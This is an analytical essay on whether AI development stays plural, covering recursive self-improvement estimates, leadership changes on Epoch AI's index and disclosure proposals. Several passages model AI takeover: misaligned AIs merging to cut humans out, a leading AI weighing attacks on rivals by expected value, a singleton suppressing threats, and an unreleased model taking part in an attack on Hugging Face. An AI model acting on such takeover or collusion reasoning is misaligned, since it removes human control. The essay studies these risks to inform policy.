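Economists can try to estimate the exponent in the equation. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask under what conditions AI progress would keep accelerating even if the number of researchers and computing power stayed fixed. They call this self-sustaining acceleration.

Better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI helps find better algorithms. The strength of this loop is the product of its steps. Suppose, for illustration, that a 1% improvement in algorithms makes AI 0.8% more capable, and that a 1% gain in capability speeds up the discovery of new improvements by 0.5%. The loop's strength is then 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. Existing algorithms also affect how hard the next ones are to find. If that effect adds 0.5, the total is 0.9. Because this is below 1, progress slows unless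 companies keep adding people and chips. If AI became more useful in research and the 0.5% rose to 0.7%, the total would be 1.06 and progress would accelerate by itself. This total plays the same role as the exponent a.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the threshold for runaway progress is a 15% rise in the productivity of AI research for each extra point on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index. Using engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, they estimate that the actual rise has been about 9% per point since coding agents appeared. Over ten points, slightly less than the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 Pro, a 9% rise per point makes research about 2.4 times as productive, and a 15% rise makes it about 4 times as productive. AI could therefore more than double researchers' productivity without causing runaway progress, because each further improvement is harder to find.

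The estimate is rough, and engineers may misjudge how much a tool helps them. Cunningham and colleagues see ample evidence that the figure has been rising, so they don't rule out crossing the threshold soon. Their result is in some tension with the AI Futures Project's November forecast of an intelligence explosion in 2027 but doesn't contradict it, since the figure may rise far enough within a year.

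They also explain why automating AI research might not be enough. An AI that proposes a thousand experiments a day is of limited use to a company with enough chips to run ten. Human judgment, data and the computing power for training could become bottlenecks in the same way. AI might also get much better at improving training code while improving slowly at everything else. A company with such an AI could top the research benchmarks for months and still lack the broader abilities needed to overpower anyone.

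### Costs, mergers and AIs that combine

Plurality could also end without any developer gaining a runaway lead. If progress depends on adding chips, companies that can't afford enough of them will fall behind, and some will sell themselves to a richer rival. Microsoft's deal with the startup Inflection, in which it hired most of the staff, shows that a rival can absorb a company without a formal takeover.

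The evidence on computing power is mixed. Epoch AI estimates that xAI trained Grok 4, released in July 2025, with about 5 × 10^26 operations, roughly 7.5 times as many as OpenAI used for GPT-5, released a month later. Epoch AI labels both estimates speculative. Grok 4 scored 147.1 on the index and GPT-5 scored 150. In April 2026 DeepSeek's V4-Pro scored 149.7 with about a fiftieth of Grok 4's computing power. Matching a level that another company has reached quickly becomes cheaper, but reaching a new level remains expensive. High costs are therefore more likely to limit the number of companies at the front than the total number of companies.

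AI systems themselves might also decide to combine. Yudkowsky has argued that superintelligent AIs could examine one another's code, work out that each would keep its promises, and cooperate in ways that leave humans out. The two misaligned AIs in *AI 2027* do something similar when they merge into Consensus-1.

Human rivals find such deals difficult because a promise is hard to trust. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein assume that AIs will have the same problem, so a follower would gain nothing by making concessions to the leader, because the leader would still benefit from attacking afterwards. If AIs could verify each other's intentions, they could avoid that war, but they could also merge, which would reduce plurality. Whether a merger is bad for people depends on the merged system's goals. AIs that merge by agreement would presumably each insist on keeping some of their own goals, so the outcome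 would be better for us if many of those AIs cared about people.

Mergers are also hard to reverse. Once a world of several powers becomes a singleton, it stays one if the singleton prevents all threats to its supremacy. If plurality had a 2% chance of ending each year, it would have about a 36% chance of lasting 50 years. Keeping AI plural for a decade is a much more modest goal than keeping it plural forever.

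### Why a leader might not break away

A company whose AI improves itself needs time to turn a lead into dominance, and its rivals are improving too. Training a new frontier model can take three to six months, so a company that is two months ahead may not finish even one round of self-improvement before its rivals begin theirs. Rounds could be faster if AI can improve the software around a model without retraining it, or learn continuously as people do, but nobody knows how far such improvements can go.

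Rivals can also join forces. In multiplayer strategy games, the other players often unite against whoever is winning, because each can see what will happen otherwise. A leader may be stronger than any one rival but weaker than all of them together. If the leader in the equation faces three followers that pool their capabilities perfectly, and the exponent is 1.5, the three together have more capability than the leader until about time 1.78. After that, the leader pulls away so fast that the coalition is useless. Rivals would therefore have to act while the leader's advantage still looked modest, which is when they would find it hardest to agree that they needed to.

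Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein argue that whether a leading AI would choose to attack depends on how much it would lose by failing. Suppose it values victory at 100 and living alongside rivals at 60. If a failed attack would leave it with 50, it gains on average by attacking whenever its chance of success is above 20%. If failure would leave it with nothing, the chance must be above 60%. They expect a leader to attack almost always unless failure carries a substantial penalty.

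More rivals make an attack less attractive, because the leader has to defeat all of them. If it has a 92% chance of beating each of five rivals, and the outcomes are independent, its chance of beating all five is about 66%. It would also have to divide its resources among five attacks, so they would take longer.

Uncertainty about who is ahead also helps plurality last. An AI that doesn't know whether it leads has to consider that another may already be preparing to attack, so it has more reason to defend itself. This makes secrecy between developers more useful than the growth model suggests. Secrecy helps the leader by slowing copying, but it also keeps the leader unsure of its lead. Public rankings of AI models reduce that uncertainty, although companies' unreleased models remain hidden.

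Some ways of preserving plurality have drawbacks that the model leaves out. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein point out that having more AI projects would shorten the lags between projects but make it harder for humanity to agree not to build dangerous AI. More variety among AIs might make it harder for one to disable all the others, but also harder to align them all with the same method. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein are more confident in measures such as better automatic patching of security flaws, which would protect people as well as rival AIs.

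### Seventeen changes of leader

Since 2023, rivals have been able to overtake the leading AI developer. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, topped Epoch AI's index for about a year, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. The second-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year while today's top models barely survive seven*, the lead has changed hands 17 times since GPT-4 lost it, and the median model has held it for about seven weeks.

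These figures exaggerate the rivalry between companies, because the new leading model often comes from the same company as the previous one. By the scores in Epoch AI's table from mid-2026, seven models led in turn between the release of GPT-5 on August 7, 2025 and that of Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. Six of them were OpenAI's and led for a total of 283 days, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro led for the other 23.

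A better measure of the rivalry is how long another company took to match each of OpenAI's leading models.

| OpenAI model | Released | Score | First rival to match it | Days later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 7, 2025 | 150.0 | Google's Gemini 3 Pro | 103 |
| GPT-5 Pro | October 7, 2025 | 150.5 | Google's Gemini 3 Pro | 42 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 11, 2025 | 154.7 | Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 | 56 |
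| GPT-5.3 Codex | February 5, 2026 | 155.9 | Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 | 70 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 5, 2026 | 157.9 | Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 | 84 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 23, 2026 | 161.3 | Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 | 47 |

The gaps average 67 days and show no clear tendency to grow, so OpenAI doesn't appear to be pulling away. Its long run at the top reflects frequent releases and a steady lead of about ten weeks.

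Small differences on the index mean little. Epoch AI gives GPT-5.5 Pro a likely range of 158 to 170, and Claude Fable 5 a nearly identical one. ProPakistani, a Pakistani news site, reported in June that Epoch AI ranked Fable 5 first, by 161 to 160, which would be Anthropic's first lead since 2024. In the table, GPT-5.5 Pro is ahead by 0.3 points. Whether Anthropic took the lead that month depends on which edition of the scores one uses, as do some of the other changes in the count.

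A ten-week lag may be long compared with the time an attack takes, even though it is short for companies competing over customers. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein give an example in which the lag lasts months, attack and defense take days, and the chance of a single winner is 92% or more. Frequent changes at the top of a ranking are therefore reassuring only if overpowering rivals would take months, for instance because it requires building factories or weapons.

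### How few companies are near the front

Few companies are close to the lead, and some have fallen behind. xAI's Grok 4 tied with OpenAI's best model in July 2025, according to the same table. xAI's Grok 4.3 Beta, released in April 2026, scored 148.9, a level OpenAI had passed eight months earlier. Meta's Muse Spark, released the same month, was about four months behind OpenAI.

Google had slipped too. On June 9, 2026, its best model in the table scored 155.1, a score OpenAI had passed four months earlier. Kokotajlo would feel more hopeful about a fast takeoff if several companies stayed within three months of the frontier, and on that date only OpenAI and Anthropic did. One strong release could bring Google back, as Gemini 3 Pro had in November, so this may have been a temporary low. Still, Google's lag shows that a list of five or six famous developers can overstate how many could restrain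 the leader at a given time.

Every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from an American company. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed by an average of 7 months, with a range of 4 to 14. Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max, for example, scored 153.2 in May 2026, about what Gemini 3 Pro had scored six months earlier. Open-weight models trail by a similar margin. If the U.S. government took control of the leading developers, as Aschenbrenner predicted, plurality at the frontier would end.

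The companies also depend on the same few chipmakers and cloud companies. The top spot on Epoch AI's index changes every few weeks, but these suppliers have hardly changed, and they have power over AI developers even without the best model of their own.

### Evidence from before the threshold

People who expect a single winner also expect a close race until one company's AI becomes good enough to speed up its own development, at which point that company suddenly pulls ahead. The changes of leader since 2024 are therefore compatible with both a lasting plurality and an eventual single winner. If Cunningham and colleagues are right that AI hasn't crossed that threshold, the whole record comes from a period in which rivals should be able to catch up with a leader fairly easily.

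The record does count against the stronger claim that one company would gain an unbeatable lead simply through scale, data or an early start. OpenAI had all three advantages in 2023 and lost its lead within a year. xAI apparently used far more computing power on Grok 4 than OpenAI used on GPT-5 and still fell behind. Neither example is much evidence of what would happen if AI did most of the research.

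The first sign of a break might be faster progress at the frontier while the lag in days between leader and follower stayed the same, so tracking only the lag would miss it. Between August 2025 and April 2026, the best score on the index rose at about 16 points a year, so a 67-day lag equaled about 3 points. If progress became four times as fast, the same lag would equal about 12 points, more than the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 Pro.

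The index can't detect a break inside a company, because Epoch AI scores only models that it or others can test. An unreleased research model was the main participant in the attack on Hugging Face. Cunningham and colleagues ask AI companies to publish how fast their algorithms are improving, how they divide research spending between people and computing power, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. These figures would give outsiders much earlier warning than a public ranking. The company that was pulling away would have the least reason to publish its figures, although they would reveal the most. This is an argument for making disclosure compulsory before any company is clearly ahead.
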